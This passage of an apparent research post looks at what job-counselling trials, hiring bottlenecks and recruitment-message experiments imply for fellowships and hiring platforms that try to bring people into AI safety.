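The researchers randomised in two stages. They first chose at random what share of the eligible graduates in each area would be offered counselling: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Then they chose at random which graduates in each area would get the offer.

The earlier example shows why the first stage matters. Twenty applicants competed for ten jobs, and six of the ten with advice found work, compared with four of the ten without it. In a hypothetical second town, another twenty equally good applicants compete for ten jobs, nobody gets advice, and half of them find work. Compared with the second town, advice raised the recipients' chance of finding work by 10 percentage points and lowered their rivals' chance by 10 points. A trial in the first town alone would show only the 20-point gap between the two groups.

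The French trial had its own version of the second town, in the areas where nobody received an offer. Eight months after the offers, graduates who had received one were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who hadn't. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in the areas without counselling. This leaves a gain of only 0.4 points:

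apparent gain (2.5) = real gain (0.4) + loss to neighbours (2.1)

More than four fifths of the apparent benefit therefore came from losses to the neighbours. An ordinary trial would have shown the 2.5-point benefit, and the government might well have expanded the programme as a result.

Even the gain over the neighbours had disappeared after twelve months, according to J-PAL, a research centre whose affiliates ran the trial. That gain came from temporary contracts, with no increase in permanent jobs. The programme mostly helped people find work a little sooner.

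Only 35% of the graduates who received an offer enrolled. If the offer made no difference to the rest, those who enrolled did about 7 points better than they would have done in the same area without an offer, which is a large effect. The graduates who received an offer but didn't enrol faced the same extra competition as everyone else without any benefit, which helps to explain why the average gain was so small.

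Crépon and colleagues concluded that the number of jobs the programme created was negligible compared with its cost. If all 100 graduates in an area received an offer and 35 enrolled, the enrolment fees alone would come to between €14,000 and €18,000. A gain of 0.4 percentage points would mean 0.4 extra jobs, so each extra job would cost at least €35,000, and the gain might last less than a year.

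### How certain the French result is

The displacement estimate is uncertain. The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated loss of 1.3 points for fixed-term jobs of more than six months wasn't significant. Neighbours should also have lost more in areas where more graduates were offered counselling, but the researchers couldn't detect this pattern, possibly because the trial was too small. An earlier J-PAL summary reported that neighbours were no worse off than graduates in areas without counselling.

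The figures also can't all be exactly right. In an area where half the graduates were offered counselling, a gain of 0.4 points for them and a loss of 2.1 points for the rest would lower stable employment by about 0.85 points overall. Counselling is unlikely to have done that, since it gave employers no reason to hire fewer people. The true loss to graduates who weren't offered counselling was probably smaller than 2.1 points, the gain to those who were was larger than 0.4, or both.

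Two other results also suggest that displacement was real. The neighbours lost more where they competed mainly with other eligible graduates, and where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive job markets, J-PAL reports a difference of 7.7 points between neighbours and graduates in areas without counselling. The trial may also have missed some of the harm, because graduates compete with older and less educated people too, and the researchers had no data on how those groups fared. In their slides for a talk about the trial, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), the researchers asked whether they had looked at the right labour market.

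Earlier studies had disagreed about displacement. Two that Crépon and colleagues mention, one of a British programme for young unemployed people and one of an online marketplace, found little or none. A French study found that a training programme worked less well where more people took part, and a Danish one suggested that help with job hunting harmed people who didn't receive it. But none of the four had randomly varied the share of people who got help, so other differences between places might explain the results.

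Economists also disagree about the theory. In the standard models, when jobseekers search harder, employers create enough jobs to absorb them, so nobody is displaced. Crépon and colleagues instead assume that each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the last, so employers create some jobs but not enough. Displacement should then be worst when jobs are scarce, and their results fit this fairly well.

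### When nearly everyone gets advice

The Danish trial also randomised the share of jobseekers who received advice in each of the country's 98 municipalities. The share was zero in ten municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44.

Altmann and colleagues found that the estimated effect of advice changed greatly when they accounted for how many other people nearby had received it. A simple comparison with the control group suggested little effect. After a year, people who had received advice were no more likely to have found a job, and those who saw only vacancy counts had earned 1.9% more. The table shows how much more people with advice earned over the year, in Danish kroner, than the control group in the same kind of area. Average earnings in the trial were about 146,000 kroner.

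| Share of local jobseekers with advice | Recommended occupations | Vacancy counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +12,746 | +12,374 | +11,415 |
| 50–75% | +1,213 | +2,985 | +63 |
| Above 75% | −2,014 | −733 | −867 |

Advice raised earnings by about 8–9% where few people received it, but had no clear effect where nearly everyone did. Unlike in France, people without advice didn't seem to be worse off, and may have gained slightly. The researchers think that people with advice moved towards the same occupations and competed with each other, while everyone else faced less competition.

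The data on applications support part of this explanation. Where few others received advice, people who saw recommendations applied to occupations with roughly half as many applications per vacancy as those the control group applied to. This advantage shrank as more people received advice and disappeared when about 64% had it, mostly because competition fell sharply for the control group. It rose only a little for people who saw recommendations, so crowding may not fully explain why their gains vanished.

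The large effects also call for caution because they depend on a small part of the country. Every participating municipality gave advice to at least 60% of its jobseekers, and the researchers measured the local share of jobseekers with advice across a person's own municipality and those bordering it. For someone with advice, that share could fall below half only if she lived next to one of the ten municipalities that gave none. It is also surprising that earnings rose by nearly 9% when recommendations redirected less than one application in a hundred, although that is a national average and people may have changed their applications more where few others had advice. The researchers checked for existing differences between places and found none that would explain the results.

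Their estimates for recommended occupations can also be used to work out the effect on all jobseekers, with and without advice. If t is the share who receive recommendations, then, compared with an area where t is close to zero:

gain for each person with advice = 18,412 + 7,915t − 26,198t

gain for each person without advice = 7,915t

Weighting these by the size of each group gives:

average gain = 26,327t − 26,198t²

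The average gain is highest when about half of jobseekers receive advice, at roughly 6,600 kroner each, or 4.5% of earnings. When everyone receives it, the gain is only about 130 kroner. These estimates assume that the effects are linear and that all the advice is of one kind, so they are rough. They also leave out employed people who wanted to change jobs, who may have been competing for the same vacancies.

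Recommendations were most useful to people who had been looking for work in occupations with few vacancies per jobseeker. People whose occupations were short of workers had less reason to look elsewhere.

### What this means for AI safety

Nearly everyone in these trials already wanted a job, and the services tried to help them find one. AI safety platforms also try to change what people want to work on. When Amina leaves her bank to protect an AI company's models, total employment may not change, but AI safety gains a security engineer. The comparable measure for these platforms is therefore the number of people working in AI safety, and the French result doesn't mean that platforms can't increase it.

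The trials offer little evidence about how easily a platform can change someone's interests. In Denmark, a few lines on a website moved a small share of applications towards related occupations. An hour with an adviser could be more persuasive, but moving from banking to AI safety is also a much bigger change. Neither the Danish figure nor the 1% rise in France is a good estimate of how many people 80,000 Hours brings into the field.

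Competitive AI safety research fellowships look like the crowded job markets where French graduates lost most. Operations jobs that employers have struggled to fill are more like the technical vacancies on oDesk, where suggesting candidates helped employers hire more people. A platform that wants the field to grow should therefore put more effort into hard-to-fill jobs, even if they produce fewer placements.

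New funding can also create jobs, which was rarely possible for the French graduates. Whether this reduces displacement across the field depends on the funder's budget. Suppose a funder pays an institute to hire two excellent candidates instead of one. If the funder has money it hasn't been able to spend well, the field gains a researcher. If its budget is fixed and already committed, it has to turn down another application, and the displaced person may be someone at a different organisation who never competed with either candidate. Counting the candidates for each job wouldn't reveal this displacement.

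The gains in France were mainly in how quickly people found jobs, which may matter more in AI safety than in an ordinary job search. A graduate who finds an ordinary job four months early gains four months' pay. Someone who believes AGI could arrive within a decade may care a lot whether a researcher starts this year or next. A platform that only helps people start sooner could still do some good, but its benefit should be measured in months gained, not whole careers.

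The Danish result suggests a risk for platforms that reach most of their market. If 80,000 Hours' portal gives similar users similar recommendations, the first few hundred users may benefit more than the next few thousand. Staff could limit how many people are recommended each vacancy or, like the French system, try to improve the overall result for all users. But they would have much less data. The French and Swedish systems used data from very large numbers of jobseekers, while many AI safety organisations hire only a few people a year.

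The two-stage design would be hard to repeat in AI safety. France has many local job markets, so researchers could offer counselling in one and not in another. But AI safety researchers from different countries apply to the same few organisations, many of them in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. If Kairos supported student groups at some universities and not others, graduates of both would still compete for the same jobs, so displacement would affect the comparison group too.

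An easier way to learn about displacement would be to track the runners-up for each job. When a platform learns of a placement, its staff could ask the employer whether there was another candidate it would have hired and, with that person's permission, find out what they were doing a year later. This would take a few weeks of work for the roughly 181 placements that 80,000 Hours attributed to its job board. Employers might misremember, and one vacancy can set off a chain of job moves that can't be fully traced. But even rough answers would be better than guessing how many runners-up leave the field.

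80,000 Hours could also repeat something like Horton's trial with its headhunting service. Staff would randomly choose which of the employers asking for help received a list of candidates, then check which vacancies were filled within three months. If employers without a list fill 60% of their vacancies and a list raises this by a fifth, to 72%, the trial would need about 240 vacancies in each group. The team ran 187 searches in one quarter of 2026, so the trial could take about eight months, or somewhat longer if several searches are for the same employer. A candidate hired from one employer's list is no longer available to employers without a list, and in a small field this displacement could make the service look better than it is.

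Applying for jobs has also become much easier since most of these trials. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing concern that AI tools lead people to apply for large numbers of jobs that don't suit them, making it harder for keen, well-suited applicants to stand out. It reports an experiment in which jobseekers could use paid advertising to show employers that they were serious. For an AI safety employer with hundreds of applications to read, a recommendation from someone who knows the candidate may now be more useful than when Horton ran his trial, and another vacancy notice may be less useful.

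## Why many applicants and unfilled jobs coexist

AI safety employers complain that they can't find the people they need, while thousands of people try to enter the field and fail. A platform that sends employers more candidates will help only if a lack of candidates is what stops them hiring.

### How many people apply

Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026. Kairos, which runs SPAR, expects to accept well over 500 people this round, or roughly one in twelve. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and is five times the size it was when Kairos took it over, but applications have grown faster than places.

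MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS's applicant numbers have grown less steadily. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth programme, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth and 2,210 for the tenth.

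Other fellowships are harder to get into. Zurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many accept under 3% of applicants, based on research she had not yet published. Many people apply to several fellowships, so their chance of getting into at least one can be higher than 3%. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to seven and getting three offers. With a 3% chance at each of seven, someone would have a 19% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. They aren't, because programmes look for similar things, so some people get several offers and many get none.

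Zurek also found that many of these fellowships make fewer offers than they have places, so people turning down offers can't explain the shortfall.

If 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finish in 2026, as Zurek expects, many will be looking for junior jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) suggests there are few. On 17 June 2026, eight organisations were advertising 69 roles between them. About 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles.

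This evidence is weak, partly because it covers only organisations whose vacancies a program can read automatically. Most titles not marked as senior or entry-level also gave no indication of seniority. In addition, any count of open roles overrepresents those that are slow to fill. If an employer hires equal numbers of junior and senior people, but junior posts take one month to fill and senior posts take six, it will advertise six times as many senior posts on a typical day. That would account for most of the gap in the snapshot.

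Unadvertised jobs distort the count in the other direction. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, guesses that more than 80% of senior hires in effective altruism happen without a public advert. So the snapshot doesn't show how many senior jobs there are, though it is consistent with employers finding them hard to fill.

### Too few supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He identified a shortage of senior people who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation may have money for more staff and still not hire them. It becomes extremely selective and looks for people who can already work without supervision.

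A simple formula shows why more applicants may not help:

hires = the smallest of (posts the employer can fund, people its staff can supervise, suitable candidates it finds)

Suppose an institute can pay eight junior researchers but can supervise only six, because it has two senior researchers who can each take three. It gets 200 applications, finds ten suitable people and hires six. The next year it gets 500 applications and finds 25 suitable people. It still hires six, but its staff have 300 more applications to read, and they turn away 19 suitable people instead of four. The extra applicants might still allow it to choose six better people, if its staff can identify them. If the institute then recruits a research manager who can supervise another three, it can hire eight, which is as many as it can pay.

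A shortage of supervisors doesn't usually leave junior posts empty, because an employer that can't supervise juniors won't advertise for them. The empty posts are the senior ones. Many of the applicants and many of the vacancies are therefore in different job markets, but an unfilled senior post can reduce junior hiring. In the example, two juniors miss out on jobs because the research manager's post is empty.

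MATS calls its report on the interviews a synthesis of impressions, and it spoke to fewer people in governance. It found that some larger organisations could supervise more staff but couldn't get approval for more posts.

Fellowships seem to have less trouble finding supervisors than employers do. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors who wanted 223 fellows between them, when it expected to accept about 80. Not all of them would have been good mentors, but mentoring a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Fellowships can also grow more easily than employers can, and MATS has moved to three programmes a year (MATS, 2026). Unless employers can supervise more people too, a fellowship will only delay some applicants' rejection by a few months.

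AI may be making this mismatch worse. Teichman's interviewees thought senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could recognise badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

### Applicants without the right skills

Generalist jobs provide the clearest case for a skills shortage. Zurek has heard that many openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. One post in a study of career changers attracted 670 applications. Policy jobs have requirements that a short course can't help people meet, such as living in Washington or Brussels, holding a particular citizenship, or having a law degree.

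BlueDot staff spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers mostly wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks from AI. Candidates didn't need years in AI safety if they had done excellent work elsewhere. BlueDot recommends its own course for learning about the field, so it benefits if employers want that knowledge, but other organisations report much the same demand.

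Barnes thinks applicants often have great credentials without being quite right for the role. Someone replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally choose one who can deliver fastest with minimal supervision over one who would be great after a couple of months' training. On this view, many applicants lack only the ability to work without much help, so the number of suitable candidates in the same pool would rise if employers had more supervisors.

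Employers may also be looking in the wrong places. Zurek wrote that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety and effective altruism. A commenter found this astounding, because environmental, labour and religious movements have been organising people for decades. Zurek said such people are hard to find, partly because their job titles don't include the word "fieldbuilding". If so, employers might find more of them through headhunters than through another advert.

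### Screening large numbers of applications

SPAR originally rejected yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then got in touch, surprised by the rejection. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag joined the programme after talking to Kairos. Most applicants who are rejected by mistake probably never find out.

Mistakes become more likely as the number of applications grows. If staff spend ten minutes on each application, 2,400 take 400 hours and 6,000 take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work for one person. Kairos had 12 staff when it reported the increase, and it has been automating much of its screening.

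MATS has studied its own screening unusually closely. In summer 2026, an AI model removed the weakest applicants and graded the rest, and mentors reviewed the 804 people who reached the last stage. MATS (2026) looked back over several programmes and found that scores on a coding test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no correlation with the ratings their mentors later gave them.

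This doesn't prove the test is useless, because only people who got in have ratings, and those who got in despite a low score probably had other strengths. But the rest of the application didn't predict ratings well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) reports that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive programmes. Each sample had 55 to 67 fellows, and if MATS fitted and tested its model on the same people, these figures are too high.

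MATS concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork. This seems right. In summer 2026, mentors ranked almost nobody from the bottom tenths of the last stage.

Poor screening doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who enter the field. A programme that fills all 126 of its places has 126 fellows, however badly it chose them. Poor screening leaves places empty only if staff wrongly decide that none of the remaining applicants is good enough. Otherwise it affects who gets in and how good they are.

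There is little sign that a larger applicant pool has produced better fellows at MATS. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of four programmes, although applications rose by two thirds between the seventh and eighth programmes. Mentors may judge fellows against others in the same programme, which would hide an improvement.

### Telling the causes apart

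The three causes call for different remedies, and each predicts something different if applications double.

| What limits hiring | Effect of twice as many applicants | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Hires stay the same | Fund research managers at some employers and see whether those employers hire more people |
| Skills | Hires rise if some of the extra applicants have the skills | Find or train a few people for posts that have stayed empty |
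| Screening | Staff have less time for each person and may miss more good ones | Ask new reviewers to spend longer on a random sample of rejected applicants |

It would also help to ask hiring managers whether they would have hired their best rejected candidate if another organisation had supervised her for the first six months. If so, the problem is a shortage of supervision; if not, she probably lacks a skill. This question would not identify good candidates whom the managers had overlooked.

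The evidence points to different causes in different programmes. At MATS in summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. That looks more like a shortage of places than of good applicants, though some mentors may not have been keen on the people they ranked lowest. A fellowship that rejects 97% of applicants and still has empty places must have a different problem. Either few applicants have the skills it needs, or its staff can't recognise those who do.

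### When everyone applies for the same jobs

Even if every applicant is good and every employer can supervise, some jobs may stay empty because too many people apply for the same places. This is called congestion. The economists He and Magnac describe hiring as an application stage followed by a screening stage that takes employers time, and problems can arise at either stage.

Suppose ten equally good people each apply to one of ten equally good jobs. If they choose at random, the chance that nobody applies for a particular job is (9/10)^10, or about 35%. On average:

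jobs filled = 10 × [1 − (9/10)^10] ≈ 6.5

So three or four people have no job, and three or four jobs have no applicant. If a platform sends all ten people to the same three jobs, at most three jobs are filled, but if it sends each person to a different job, all ten can be filled.

Attracting more applicants is a wasteful way to fill jobs. If 20 people each apply for one of 10 jobs at random, about 8.8 jobs are filled on average, but more than 11 people are left without one. If all 20 apply for the same three jobs, at most three are filled. Better coordination fills more jobs than doubling the number of applicants, and nobody has to be turned away.

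In practice, people apply for several jobs. If all ten people apply for all ten jobs, every job has applicants, but employers have to read 100 applications instead of ten. Several employers may also make offers to the same person. One applicant, yeedrag, had an offer from the ERA fellowship but accepted one from Astra, Constellation's fellowship, and then withdrew from the final interview at LASR, a London programme. ERA and LASR had both spent time assessing someone who went elsewhere. A programme can fill a declined place from its waiting list if the next person hasn't already accepted something else.

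### Recommending different jobs to different people

An ordinary recommendation system shows each person the jobs that suit her best, which crowds applicants toward the same jobs. Guillaume Bied and co-authors have worked on a way to avoid this using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that originally dealt with the cheapest way to move goods to where they are needed. In job recommendation, applicants take the place of goods, and the aim is to find the best overall match while limiting how many people each job attracts.

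Suppose a system scores how well two people would suit two jobs:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 9 |
| Joel | 9 | 4 |

Both people suit Job A best, so an ordinary system recommends it to both. Priya gets it, Joel gets nothing, and the total is 10. If each job can take only one person, the best plan is to send Priya to Job B and Joel to Job A, for a total of 18. Sending Priya to Job A and Joel to Job B would total only 14.

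With more people, the calculation is:

choose x to make the sum of (x × fit) over all pairs as large as possible

Here x is the share of a person's recommendations that goes to a given job. Each person's shares add up to 1, and the shares going to each job can't add up to more than the number of applicants it can use. A designer can also make the system favor spreading each person's recommendations over several jobs, which makes it less sensitive to small differences in the scores.

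Priya might reasonably object that the system showed her Job B when Job A suits her better. A platform could show her both and explain that Job A already has many applicants. She would then make the choice herself, and this might still reduce crowding. The French trial used employer recommendations to spread people out in a similar way, and its small effect on employment shows how much the results depend on whether people follow the advice.

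The method also needs reliable scores and a good estimate of how many people each employer can use. MATS's difficulty in predicting which fellows would do well suggests that scores for research roles can't be precise. Rough scores are enough for a platform to avoid the worst crowding, for example by recommending less popular fellowships to people who seem equally suited to several. But an employer that can't supervise anyone can't use any applicants, however good the recommendations are.

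### What rejection costs applicants

yeedrag recorded about 63 hours on the seven applications. MATS took 22 of them, Astra 17.5 and SPAR nine, while each of the other four took three or four. Most applicants probably spend less, because yeedrag got further than most people do.

The summer 2026 figures from MATS allow a rough estimate of the time its rejected applicants spent. The estimate assumes somewhat fewer hours per person than yeedrag recorded.

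| When the application ended | People | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 212 | 2 | 424 |
| Second stage | 1,187 | 5 | 5,935 |
| Third stage, without an offer | 678 | 15 | 10,170 |
| All | 2,077 | | 16,529 |

That is about nine years of full-time work, or 131 hours for every offer MATS made. Over 60% of that time comes from applicants who reached the third stage, so rejecting unlikely candidates sooner would save more time than shortening the first form.

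The total time applicants spend across the field is much less certain. If fellowships accept 3% to 8% of applicants, filling 2,000 places takes 25,000 to 67,000 applications. At four hours each, that is 55 to 150 years of full-time work. Some of this time is useful, since people reuse their answers and sometimes learn from the process. yeedrag thought ERA's interview questions were very valuable.

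Rejection can also discourage applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares letters from more than 20 organisations, warns that people may leave AI safety if they can't find a programme that suits them. Careless handling makes rejection worse. yeedrag reports that the Center for Human-Compatible AI accidentally invited every applicant to its second stage, then rejected many of them an hour later. Another programme, MARS, sent an email that revealed the names of everyone it had rejected in that round.

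Repeated rejections also disillusioned graduates looking for jobs in effective altruism around 2019, and people have made similar complaints since. One person replying to Barnes compared the movement to a vegan restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city but runs out after the first 50 customers.

Barnes argues that work on the world's problems can be short of talented people even if the movement isn't, and that almost all the jobs in which people can do a lot of good are outside the movement. This is a good reason for applicants to look more widely, but it leaves open another commenter's question of whether the movement should create more jobs before it tries to attract more people.

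### Whether the best candidates are still scarce

Someone could accept all this and still favor more outreach. If a few people do most of the good, as Kairos believes, it might be worth attracting thousands of applicants to find another ten outstanding ones. Kairos reports that many more of its recent applications are poor, but that the number of good ones has also risen, though more slowly. It had so many highly qualified applicants that it planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November.

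So top candidates can be scarce even when applicants are plentiful. But outreach finds more of them only if staff can recognise them. MATS's results suggest that a written application isn't enough, which may be why Teichman's interviewees gave so much weight to having worked with a candidate. It also matters whether the extra ten would have applied anyway.

Kairos claims that its most promising participants now contribute within five to nine months. If that is right, it could greatly ease the shortage of supervisors. Suppose an institute can supervise six juniors at once. It can take on three new people a year if each needs close supervision for two years, but about ten if each needs only seven months, as long as it has the money.

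However, the estimate leaves out most participants, and Kairos bases it largely on how quickly the best ones move into AI safety. Someone can start work within seven months and still need a lot of help. Hiring managers who say they have no time to train juniors are better placed to judge how much help new hires need, though they may be relying on experience with less able juniors.

### What would help

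The easiest remedy is to publish the odds. A fellowship could state how many people applied last time, how many got in, and how long each stage took. Separate figures for each subject would be more useful than an average. At MATS, about 2% of applicants who chose computing infrastructure as one of their subjects got an offer, compared with 6% of those who chose empirical research (some chose both). But publishing the odds could put off good people who lack confidence, while overconfident ones apply anyway. A short first stage with a quick answer would help more, because people wouldn't have to judge their own chances.

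Sharing parts of an application also saves time. yeedrag could use the same references and coding test score for MATS and Astra, and copied many answers from one form to another. Kairos hopes to build a single application system for research programmes on top of Talent Commons. But people will apply to more programmes if it takes less effort. If 1,000 people each send seven applications instead of three, staff receive 7,000 instead of 3,000. A shared form should therefore limit how many programmes people can choose, or have them rank their choices. The programmes could also share the work of reviewing applications, but then one bad judgement could count against someone at every programme.

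A more direct way to fill empty places is to refer people who almost got into one programme to another. Zurek suggests letting them go straight to the interview stage there. American medicine has a simple version of this. A speaker in SCAI's *Mechanics of the Match with Q&A*, a recording from a society of heart specialists, explains that after doctors are matched to fellowships, unmatched applicants and programmes with empty places receive lists of each other and can then make contact.

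AI safety fellowships could also share applicants with other programmes, if the applicants agree. They could start with the 63 people on MATS's waiting list, whom mentors have already ranked. Staff at other programmes might not trust MATS's judgement or might be looking for something else, but they would only have to read 63 applications to see whether anyone suited them. Sharing lists like this would also show whether the empty places could have been filled. If other programmes interviewed these people and still rejected them, poor screening would be a less likely explanation for the empty places.

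Most rejection letters are much less useful. Nearly half of those compared in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good, a training programme, has seven rejection letters for different reasons for rejection, and invites some overqualified applicants to teach. Other organisations can copy the letters in *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*. Better letters take little effort, but nobody seems to have measured whether they keep people in the field.

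Giving applicants honest odds, sharing application forms and referring candidates waste less of people's time and may fill existing places, but they won't create jobs at employers who have nobody to supervise new staff. The field needs more supervisors to create those jobs, and Zurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that its research managers helped the median mentor get 10% more done. Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR, and MATS has planned a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers.

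These plans will take time, and a researcher who becomes a manager has less time for research. But one extra supervisor might allow an employer to hire three people it would otherwise have turned away. Adding a fellow costs MATS $40,800, so 63 more would cost about $2.6 million. Some of that money might do more good if it paid for managers at the organisations where those fellows hope to work. Matching platforms could help by focusing their searches on experienced managers, including people from universities and technology companies who have never applied for a job in AI safety.

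## How outreach and screening decide who gets through

Who enters a field depends on who applies and on how likely each kind of applicant is to get in. Outreach mainly affects who applies, while screening affects their chances. A platform that wants different people to enter AI safety has to work out whether those people aren't applying or are being screened out.

Take a fellowship with 1,000 applicants. Of these, 700 are insiders, who already have ties to AI safety or effective altruism, and 300 are outsiders, who have none. The fellowship accepts 5% of the insiders and 2% of the outsiders, so 35 insiders and six outsiders get in. Outsiders are 30% of the applicants but only 15% of the entrants. In general:

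outsiders per insider = (outsider applicants ÷ insider applicants) × (outsider pass rate ÷ insider pass rate)

Here that is 300/700 × 2/5, or about one outsider for every six insiders. The fellowship can change the mix by finding more outsiders, by accepting more of those who already apply, or both.

| Change | Insiders accepted | Outsiders accepted | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35 | 6 | 15% |
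| Twice as many outsiders apply | 35 | 12 | 26% |
| Outsiders pass at 5% | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| Both | 35 | 30 | 46% |

Equalising the pass rates brings in more outsiders than doubling their applications, because insiders are two and a half times as likely to get in. It also wastes less of people's time, since doubling outsiders' applications adds 294 rejections along with six entrants.

The table assumes that the fellowship can add places. If it has only 41 and both pass rates fall in proportion, outsiders get the same share as in the table, but they take places from insiders. Four or five insiders lose a place if twice as many outsiders apply, and about six do if the pass rates are equal.

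Outsiders may be less well prepared than insiders, so a gap in pass rates doesn't prove that the fellowship is treating them unfairly. But a gap can also build up over several stages without anyone noticing. If outsiders are 90% as likely as insiders to pass each stage of an eight-stage process, they are only 43% as likely to pass all eight.

### Adverts that attract different people

People who respond to a new advert may be better or worse than the usual applicants, so a recruiter can't assume they will pass at the same rate.

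In 2010 the Zambian government was hiring health workers for rural communities in 48 districts. Officials wanted skilled people but worried that advertising the job as a career would attract applicants who cared less about their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*. The recruitment posters emphasised the chance to move up to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer in a random half of the districts, and serving the community in the other half. All the recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about their career prospects, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied.

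The career posters attracted more able and ambitious people. Among the 1,585 applicants who came to an interview, those who saw the career posters had an average exam score of 24.8, compared with 23.3 for those who saw the community posters, and 25% of them hoped to reach a higher rank, compared with 19%. They scored slightly lower on a measure of concern for the community, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups were about 30% women, with an average age of about 26, so a recruiter who looked only at sex and age would have missed the differences in exam scores and ambition.

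Screening then removed part of the difference. In each community, a panel of health officials and local residents chose two people. An applicant with no particular strengths had about a 9% chance of being chosen. Having one of the three best exam scores added 15 to 19 percentage points to that chance, while being among the three most concerned for the community added 3 to 7. Yet the people the panels chose scored 2.55 on concern for the community in both halves of the trial. If the panels had chosen at random, the typical scores would have been 2.46 with the career posters and 2.54 with the other posters.

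Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that a very able person usually has better-paid options, so if she applies for a modest job in a village, she probably cares about the work. Among less able applicants, the career posters did attract people who cared less, but the panels rarely hired them.

Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served. The health workers reported their own visits by text message, but clinic records and a household survey supported the result.

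The posters may have raised some hopes that the job didn't fulfil. By 2019, only five of the 307 original health workers had applied to train for a higher post. James Wintrup criticised the trial in 2021 as an example of the harm such experiments can do, and Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood it. An AI safety employer that also recruits by advertising career prospects should at least check that those prospects exist.

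### Postcards from the police

The police force in Chattanooga, Tennessee, was 78% white and 93% male, in a city where 56% of people were white. Linos (2021), in *Nudging Diversity*, describes an experiment there on whether a different message would bring in different applicants. Nearly 10,000 households, chosen at random from about 22,000, received a postcard with one of four messages. The others received nothing. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) gives the share of people in each group who applied:

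| Postcard | Applied |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21% |
| Serving the community | 0.32% |
| Making an impact | 0.44% |
| A long-term career | 0.56% |
| A challenge | 0.60% |

Only the career and challenge messages produced an increase significant at the 5% level. Among people of colour, these two messages made applying about four times as likely. The extra applicants did as well on tests as the control group and were no more likely to drop out.

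These results are based on small numbers. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool*, 73 people applied in total, and eight of those who had received a postcard joined the force. The most successful message probably brought in about 15 applicants, and the result for people of colour is based on even fewer.

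The Council on Criminal Justice puts the cost at $500 per recruit, dividing the $4,000 spent on postcards by eight recruits. This assumes that none of the eight would have joined without a postcard. About 48 of the applicants had received one, and at the control group's rate about 21 of them would have applied anyway. If the same share of the recruits would have joined anyway, the postcards brought in four or five additional recruits at roughly $900 each, which is still cheap.

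The service message had little effect, even though helping people in the community ranked first when the Behavioral Insights Team asked 1,194 serving officers why they had taken the job. People who respond to that message may already have thought of joining the police, so they would learn nothing new from hearing it again. Coefficient Giving likewise surveyed people already in or near AI safety, so its results may not be a good guide to what would interest an experienced nurse or accountant.

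Later trials in other cities didn't produce a message that works everywhere. In South Bend, Indiana, a postcard about identity made people seven times as likely to complete an application, and in Tacoma, Washington, one about belonging worked best. City of Tacoma's *Behavioral Insights* (2024) reports that the postcard was significantly better at recruiting women or people of colour. But when the Behavioral Insights Team combined results from Tacoma, Chattanooga and South Bend, postcards in general didn't significantly raise the share of women and Black applicants. In the combined data, the service message significantly raised the share of Black applicants and the challenge message didn't, which is nearly the opposite of what the Chattanooga results suggested.

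The trial in Washington, DC, shows why looking at shares isn't enough. Postcards made women 2.5 times as likely to apply, but they also almost halved men's likelihood of applying, so women's share of applicants would have risen even if no more women had applied. The drop among men seems to have come mainly from a postcard that combined the challenge message with a photo of a male officer.

AI safety platforms could run the same kind of trial cheaply. 80,000 Hours could randomly show similar people advertisements with different messages. One might describe the danger from AI, another an interesting technical problem, and a third a particular job for someone with ten years in finance. Staff would need to track people until employers hired or rejected them, because the message that attracts the most outsiders may attract people employers don't want to hire.

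### Raising a pass rate without lowering the standard

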